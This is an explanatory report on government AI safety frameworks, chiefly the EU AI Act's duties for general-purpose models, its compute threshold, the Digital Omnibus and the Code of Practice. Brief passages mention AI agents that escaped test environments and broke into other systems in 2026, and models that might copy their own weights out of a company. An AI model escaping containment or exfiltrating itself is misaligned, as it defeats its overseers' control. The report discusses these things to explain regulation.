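# Government AI safety frameworks in the US, UK, EU and UN, and how far they bind

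## What makes a commitment binding

Government AI safety frameworks are the laws, orders, agreements and declarations that public authorities use to try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. These harms range from help with cyberattacks or biological weapons to AI systems acting outside their developers' control. Most of the frameworks concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The frameworks differ widely in legal force. As of December 2026, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the EU's rules for such models, while the United Kingdom's testers depend on companies agreeing to give them access.

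Four public actors matter most here. The European Union (EU) makes law that applies directly in its 27 member states, and the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models. In the United States, presidents have issued executive orders and collected promises from companies, some state legislatures have passed laws, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. The United Kingdom has relied mainly on its AI Security Institute (AISI) and on diplomacy. The United Nations has 193 member states, and its General Assembly adopts resolutions on AI. The timeline below also has one entry for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

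| Date | Actor | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US | Voluntary commitments by AI companies to the White House |
| October 2023 | US | Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | UK and other states | Bletchley Declaration; AI Safety Institute (now AISI) |
| March 2024 | UN | First General Assembly resolution on AI |
| May 2024 | UK and South Korea | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul |
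| August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe | Framework Convention on AI opens for signature |
| January 2025 | US | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | France and other states | Paris summit declaration |
| July 2025 | EU | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | UN | Resolution on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
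| September 2025 | US (California) | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| February 2026 | India and other states | New Delhi summit declaration |
| August 2026 | EU | Commission's power to fine model providers begins |
| September 2026 | US | White House Accord (the Accord) |

Few of these instruments are law in the ordinary sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts only one binding international instrument, the Council of Europe's convention, and classes the other international ones as soft law. Soft law means written norms, such as codes, declarations and guidelines, that are not legally binding in themselves but can have legal or practical effects. A political commitment is a promise by a government or company that is not meant to create legal duties.

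### Obligation, precision and delegation

A document's wording is a poor guide to its legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 governance instruments and found 94 requirements phrased with "must", most of them outside hard law. Treaties, in turn, can be worded as aspirations.

Political scientists and lawyers who study agreements between states have a better way to sort them. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes any rule or commitment along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a party is legally bound, so that others may judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of law. Precision is how exactly the rule states what the party must do, and so how little room it leaves for reasonable disagreement about its meaning. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given someone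 else, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law, in this scheme, covers commitments that are weaker on one or more of the three. This report uses the term more narrowly, for norms without binding force.

Each dimension can vary independently of the others. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a treaty and binds its parties, but most of its substantive commitments are general exhortations, so a government could do very little and still claim to have kept them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and human rights in Europe, was fairly precise, but its signatories took care not to be bound by it and specified that nobody could register it with the UN as a treaty. The 1963 treaty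 banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body.

Lawyers look for signs that the parties meant to be bound. Abbott and colleagues list the usual ones: the language of obligation, a requirement of ratification (a state's formal agreement, after signing a treaty, to be legally bound by it), registration with the UN, and a title such as "Convention". Lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. According to the US State Department's manual, very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often indicate that the parties did not intend a legal duty.

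Vagueness weakens a commitment less when a court or agency can settle what it means. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have worked out what that covers case by case for more than a century. Europe's competition rules began almost as vague and became more precise in the same way. Without such a body, the people who interpret a vague rule are mostly the people it is supposed to restrain. This matters for AI because many of the duties now written down for developers are to "assess" or "mitigate" risks that nobody can yet measure well. How far those duties bind depends largely on whether the developer has the final say on what those words mean.

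A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is more precise than "drive slowly", but drivers who normally do 50 might slow down only for the vaguer rule.

### Binding, enforceable and obeyed

A binding commitment creates a legal duty for a named party, whether or not anyone can effectively enforce it. The duty is enforceable if some body can investigate a breach and sanction or remedy it. Whether the party complies depends on its interests, competence and reputation as well as on the law. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers can still ask whether legal form affects conduct.

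Enforcement alone doesn't determine whether people obey a rule. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. They argued that when states fall short, the causes are usually ambiguous texts, a lack of administrative capacity or changed social and economic conditions, so help and transparency do more good than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but disputed the lesson drawn from it. They describe a school-board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district with no such cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but she has not checked whether her own orchestras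 switched to easier pieces. States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their pieces, so a clean record may only mean that they promised little. One needs to know the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it.

In their model, two states each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, and each can deter the other from cheating only by threatening to raise its own tariffs again for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts deepen. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is plausible well beyond trade. An AI company has little to gain by breaking a promise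 to publish a safety policy, but a great deal to gain by breaking a promise to hold back a finished model for three months while a rival ships.

Threatening sanctions may make parties less willing to cooperate voluntarily. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite studies of private contracts in which this seems to happen, and suggest that it could also happen between states. This is a reason to design penalties carefully, though it offers little guidance for dealing with a party that was never willing to cooperate voluntarily.

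### Six questions to ask of any framework

The three dimensions come from the study of treaties. AI safety frameworks also include company pledges and presidential orders, so it helps to split delegation into checks on compliance and consequences for breaches, and to add two more dimensions, who owes the duty and how they can get out of it.

1. Who is bound? A rule may bind a company, a government department or a state, and a duty on one does not automatically pass to another.
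2. Is there a legal duty?
3. How precise is it? Could two honest readers agree on whether a given act broke it?
4. Who can check? Someone may have a right to documents and to the model itself, or may have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.
5. What follows a breach? The answers run from bad press through lost contracts to fines and removal from the market.
6. How easily can it be withdrawn? Some commitments last until a legislature votes, others until somebody edits a web page.

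### Why governments choose soft law

Governments use little hard law on AI, though it may be more credible than soft law. In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered an explanation of why governments choose soft law, which *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) sets out together with later work. Soft law is quicker and easier to negotiate, because parties bargain hardest over words that a court may later hold against them. It also requires governments to give up less sovereignty, which matters most in sensitive areas such as national security. When governments do not yet know how a technology will develop, soft law lets them try something, learn from it and revise it, whereas a treaty or statute might fix a mistake in place. These reasons fit AI rather well, as a testing method can go out of date in months and a statute may take years to pass.

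Soft law can be a step toward hard law. The 1985 ozone convention was vague, but two years later it gained a precise and binding protocol, signed in Montreal. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Abbott and Snidal held that soft law is often preferable "on its own terms", whether or not it leads to hard law.

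The main objection to soft law is that it lets parties take credit for a promise without changing what they do. Shaffer and Pollack cite the international lawyer Jan Klabbers, who warned that soft instruments can conceal the use of administrative power. The Accord drew the same suspicion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to companies to "police yourselves".

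The objection is serious, but it also applies to binding treaties. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, observes that states often negotiate treaties that essentially enshrine the status quo so that violations will be rare. Such treaties are legally binding but change little. Some defenders of soft law argue that it allows deeper cooperation, since parties will promise more if they need not fear enforcement. Downs and colleagues would expect the opposite, because in their model deeper agreements need heavier punishment to survive. Both could be right, since parties may promise more without enforcement and then fail to follow through. A bold pledge is therefore weak evidence of deeper cooperation until someone has compared the signatory's conduct with what it did before or with what its competitors do.

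### One promise in five legal forms

If an AI company promises "we will test our models before release", it leaves open what counts as a test, who runs it, and whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. The promise also allows the company to release a model that fails. A developer could keep it by running a ten-minute check and ignoring the result. Changing the promise's legal form would not solve these problems unless someone also rewrote the sentence or gained the authority to interpret it.

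If the sentence is a pledge on the company's website, it is a political commitment. Journalists and customers can publicly criticise the company for breaking it, but they have no right to see the tests, and the company can delete the pledge. However, many countries forbid businesses to mislead their customers, so a company that claimed to have tested a model when it had not might break the law. Consumer law would then impose a duty not to deceive, which is narrower than a duty to test.

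If the company puts the same sentence in a contract with, for example, a hospital that buys the model, it becomes a legal duty owed to the hospital. The hospital can bargain for a right to read the test reports. If the company skips the tests, the hospital can go to court, usually for money to cover its loss, and may be able to end the contract. Outsiders generally cannot enforce the clause, so a patient at another hospital cannot insist on the tests. The company and the hospital can also drop the clause whenever both agree.

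A US president uses an executive order to direct federal agencies, and can reach private companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the executive. For example, an order might tell agencies to buy only tested models, which would require testing only from companies that want federal business. Officials answer to their superiors for carrying out the order. Executive orders usually include a clause denying outsiders any right to sue over them, and the next president can revoke them on the first day in office.

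A statute can bind every developer in a defined class, including those that never promised anything. The legislature can define "test" and "release" itself or leave that to an agency, and it can give the agency inspectors and the power to fine. Ending the duty normally takes another vote of the legislature or a court ruling that the statute is invalid. But the legislature has to provide for these definitions and powers. If it enacts the duty alone and names nobody to check compliance, the duty is still binding, but hardly anyone can enforce it.

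Under a testing treaty, states make the commitment, each promising that developers on its territory will test their systems. Once a state ratifies, it owes that duty to the other parties. A company usually owes nothing until the state passes its own law, although courts in some countries apply certain treaties directly. If the state does nothing, an injured state can claim reparation or take proportionate countermeasures, though it may hesitate to do so against a powerful neighbour. Treaties can also be easy to leave. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that came to see faster AI development as vital to its security could leave a testing treaty on those terms without breaking it.

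## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a regulation, a type of law that the EU's founding treaties make directly binding in every member state. Companies in Lisbon and Helsinki therefore have the same duties under the same text. National parliaments did not have to pass their own laws to put the Act into effect, as they would for an EU directive, which sets a goal and leaves each country to legislate for it. Member states still have some tasks, such as appointing authorities to supervise most AI products, and their slowness in completing them later helped to delay part of the Act.

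Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most other regulators have issued. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a set of rules graded by risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Act therefore regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

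### Reach beyond Europe

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or in a third country (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model). Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, so a Californian developer with paying customers in Dublin is a provider. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies in scope.

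The Act reaches further for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models, than for the models themselves. It also covers a system's provider or professional user abroad if someone uses the system's output in the EU. An Indian firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Paris could be covered even if it sells no software in Europe. The model rules have no such clause, so a developer that keeps its model off the EU market altogether generally has no obligations under them. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before entering the market, so that the AI Office can request documents from that representative.

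### Rules for systems and rules for models

The Act bans a short list of practices, including systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and certain forms of social scoring (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Since 2 December 2026, under an amending law called the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A general image generator breaks this ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

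High-risk systems are the tier below the banned ones, and they are lawful but heavily regulated. Some are safety components of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts. When it proposed the Omnibus, the European Commission listed their requirements as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A lighter tier of rules covers transparency. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, and providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video and audio.

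The rules for general-purpose models apply in addition to these tiers, because one model can be used in products at every level of risk. If a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on another company's model, the toolmaker will have to meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's developer has to meet the rules for model providers. The rules for model providers matter most for AI safety because they apply to the companies that train frontier models.

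### What every model provider owes

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rough test. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The threshold is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large dataset. The Commission's experts checked it against eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Models of this size are small by the standards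 of the large developers, so the threshold covers a great many companies.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for all of these providers:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
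- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright owners to opt out of having their work mined for data;
- to publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the authorities. The article is about documents, and nothing in it requires a provider to make its model safe. Its main use for safety is that the AI Office can later compare what a company wrote down with what it did.

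Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights (the parameter values) and architecture, are exempt from the first two duties, since anyone can already inspect the model. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

A company that adapts someone else's model does not usually become the provider of a new one. The guidelines set the threshold at adaptations that use roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few adapters come near that.

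### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The article on these models does not list particular dangers. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it named cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua.

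*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places four more duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the models. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

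The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. On that wording, even an alarming near miss is not a serious incident.

The duties vary a good deal in how much they leave open:

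| Duty | What the text fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Minimum contents, in an annex | How much detail is enough |
| Information for companies building on the model | Minimum contents, in an annex | What gives a "good understanding"; what counts as a trade secret |
| Copyright policy | Providers must identify and respect opt-outs | Which technology to use |
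| Summary of training content | The AI Office's template | What is "sufficiently detailed" |
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Two weeks; a compute threshold | Whether a model below the threshold is capable enough to count |
| Evaluation | Adversarial testing, with records | Which tests, and what result is a bad one |
| Risk mitigation | Development, release and use all count | How much risk may remain |
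| Incident reporting | Who receives the report | How soon, and with how much information |
| Cybersecurity | Model and physical infrastructure | What level is "adequate" |

The Act is fairly precise about paperwork but less so about the duties that bear most directly on catastrophic harm. The largest gap is that Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a company must hold a model back. It also does not require anyone's approval before release.

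The rule is still stricter than a promise to test. A ten-minute check would not satisfy it, because state-of-the-art methods take far longer. A provider that ran proper tests and ignored the results would break the separate duty to mitigate risks. The Commission can assess whether a provider's choices are "adequate", and the EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions. A provider can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice until an official European standard exists, or by persuading the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

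### The 10^25 threshold

The Act applies stricter rules to models with high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guidelines' figure for general-purpose models. Developers can estimate training compute before they have a model to test, so authorities don't have to wait for a model to cause harm before deciding whether it needs the stricter rules.

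For a language model, a common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is over the line.

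The provider then has to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows two weeks from when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The model in the example would cross 10^25 after about 8.3 trillion tokens, five-sixths of the way through its training. But companies plan and pay for such runs well in advance, so the two weeks would probably start much earlier, once the developer had committed to the full run.

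When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model might succeed by presenting poor test results. The provider has the burden of proof, and if its evidence falls short, the Commission must reject the argument and treat the model as one with systemic risk.

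Suppose the same developer stops training at 8 trillion tokens. The total is then 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4 percent below the threshold. The presumption no longer applies, even though the model would probably be almost as capable as the one trained on 10 trillion tokens.

The model may not stay below the threshold for long, because the Act counts cumulative compute. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune the model to write code, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold.

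A model below the Act's compute threshold can still count as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A very efficient model could have them at any level of compute, and its provider would then have to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and the number of businesses using it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

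In practice, the threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof. A company whose model is above the threshold must show that the model is not dangerous enough for the stricter rules, while the Commission may have to show that a model below it is dangerous enough, usually with less information than the developer has.

Compute is also a rough guide to capability. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, a fifth of the figure for the 200-billion-parameter model. Training methods also improve, so the same compute produces more capability every year. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and for adding benchmarks of capability,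 and Article 51 lets the Commission do both without a new statute.

As of late July 2026, the training-compute threshold for systemic-risk models was still 10^25 floating-point operations. France and Germany had pushed to raise it a year earlier to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission included a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but gave work on the systemic-risk criteria lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months and reported that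 the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

Raising the threshold would spare companies whose models are well behind the frontier and let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models. But it would also put more of the efficient, highly capable models below the threshold, where the Commission has to identify them itself. If the Commission raises the threshold without also developing tests of capability, it will probably miss some models that the stricter rules exist to cover.

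### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If a defence ministry builds a targeting system on a commercial model, the targeting system is outside the Act, but the model's developer must still meet its obligations for the model it sells to everyone else.

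The Act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's experimental model would normally qualify, but a company's product would not, even if scientists were its main customers.

The exclusion that matters most for frontier developers covers work before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* identifies it in two provisions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) removes such activities from the Act's scope. Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

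Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development. *Recital 115*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for cybersecurity "along the entire model lifecycle", where appropriate. A company can also place a model on the market without selling it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a recital under which a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service is normally treated as having placed the model on the market. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

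The text therefore gives some support to both readings when a developer lets an unreleased frontier model write its software. The developer could call the work research before release, and the Commission could answer that the company had already put the model to use. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, which somewhat favours the developer. The question became urgent in 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems.

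### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The EU staggered the Act's start, and the Omnibus then moved some of the dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; most transparency duties |
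| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; marking duties for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

For their first year, the duties of model providers were binding but not yet enforceable by the Commission.

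The Omnibus did not change the articles on classifying models or on their providers' duties. Its main effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, by sixteen months for sensitive uses and by twelve months for regulated products. It also weakened a duty that had already taken effect. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

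The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that the technical standards for putting the high-risk requirements into engineering practice were late, as were many of the national authorities that were to supervise them. They argued that applying the rules on time risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* similarly says that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements begin. This is a fair point where duties are vague, because a company told to make its system sufficiently accurate, with no standard to follow and no regulator to consult, might spend heavily and still misjudge what the law required.

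One argument against the delay is that job applicants and borrowers must wait another sixteen months for safeguards the EU had promised them, though companies already use AI to judge them. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus confirms that this exemption extends to further copies of the same system. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

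The lack of standards may not have made a delay necessary. The duties for general-purpose models began in 2025 without a European standard, and the Commission relied on the Code of Practice in the meantime. A similar arrangement might have worked for at least some high-risk uses, although these involve far more companies and depend on national authorities, many of which did not yet exist.

One postponement can also lead to others. The Omnibus includes a request that the Commission have supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

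The Omnibus also shows how hard it is to loosen a statute. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council had to agree on every change before it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to begin. Even with strong political support, the process took about eight months, and companies could not be sure until the last week that the old deadline would no longer apply.

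## The EU Code of Practice: voluntary to sign, with legal effects

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of what the AI Act leaves open, such as how providers should test their most capable models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is soft law, so a company that breaks it does not automatically break the law. But the Act lets providers rely on the Code to show they have met their legal duties, and the Commission supervises signatories differently from other providers.

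Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is to encourage codes of practice that cover at least the duties of model providers in Articles 53 and 55. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. The European Commission counts over 1,600 written submissions and more than 1,400 participants, including companies, academics, copyright owners and member states. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), the Code was published on 10 July 2025 and formally approved on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

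### Codes, standards and guidelines

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under *Article 40* (Future of Life Institute), once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a model that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. Following the Code does not create this presumption.

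Suppose the Commission doubts that a company tested its model properly. If the company followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission has to show that the company still breached the Act. If the company followed the Code, it has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can find that evidence insufficient. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

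The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the Act. Nobody signs them, and CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that they are not legally binding. They still affect every provider because the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act, but the EU's courts may interpret the Act differently.

| Text | Who writes it | Effect of following it |
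|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and others | Helps a provider demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | The law presumes compliance |
| Common specifications | The Commission, if standards are late or unsatisfactory | The law presumes compliance |
| Guidelines | The Commission | The provider acts on the Commission's reading of the Act |

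The Commission could once have made the Code compulsory. The original Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, allowed it to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power in July 2026, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*. The Commission can still write common rules for all providers if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, but it can't force a company to follow a Code it considers adequate.

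### What a signature changes

A company joins by sending the AI Office a form signed by a senior executive with authority to bind the company. Signing doesn't change the company's duties under the Act, but it gives the company a simpler way to prove that it has met them. The European Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, and promises them "increased trust" because they are open about their measures.

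Providers that have not signed the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. These providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Signing may also reduce a fine. The Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says only that it "may" treat commitments a company has implemented as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances.

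The Commission also promised that, in the first year, it would not reproach signatories for failing to implement everything at once. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work followed the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

### From the framework to the release decision

The safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with the Safety and Security Framework, a document in which the company explains how it will assess systemic risks, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as capabilities grow and who is responsible for each task. The company also estimates when its models will pass the highest risk tier any of them has reached.

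The company must approve the framework "no later than four weeks" after notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and "no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market". It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within "five business days" of approval. The company then reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. A near miss (a serious incident that could have happened but did not) can be such a reason.

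The company next identifies the risks from its model. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

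It must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or concentration of power, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

To analyse a risk, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and normally gives independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

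The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four main risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. It must justify why using these tiers keeps risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail. For example, a company might define one tier for models that can break into a weakly defended network unaided, and a higher tier for models that can break into a well-defended one. It might accept the lower tier if it screens users, and rule out releasing a model in the higher tier until it has better safeguards. If a new model narrowly fails the test for the higher tier, the margin may require the company to treat it as having reached that tier, because testing often misses some of what a model can do.

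Signatories agree to proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and they may have to restrict or withdraw it. Article 55 has no such explicit rule. The chapter also defines "use" to include the company's own use, so it covers models that staff use before release. It is unclear whether the Act itself covers them.

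Safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and opening access in stages. The company must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders and for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter counts AI models among possible insiders, since a model might copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

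The chapter also divides responsibility within the company. One step larger companies can take toward satisfying this part is to appoint a senior executive to monitor risk who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for applying these rules.

### The model report and incident deadlines

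Before release, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. The report contains the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so officials can check the company's interpretation. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

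Companies must give the AI Office the report "by the time they place a model on the market". A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

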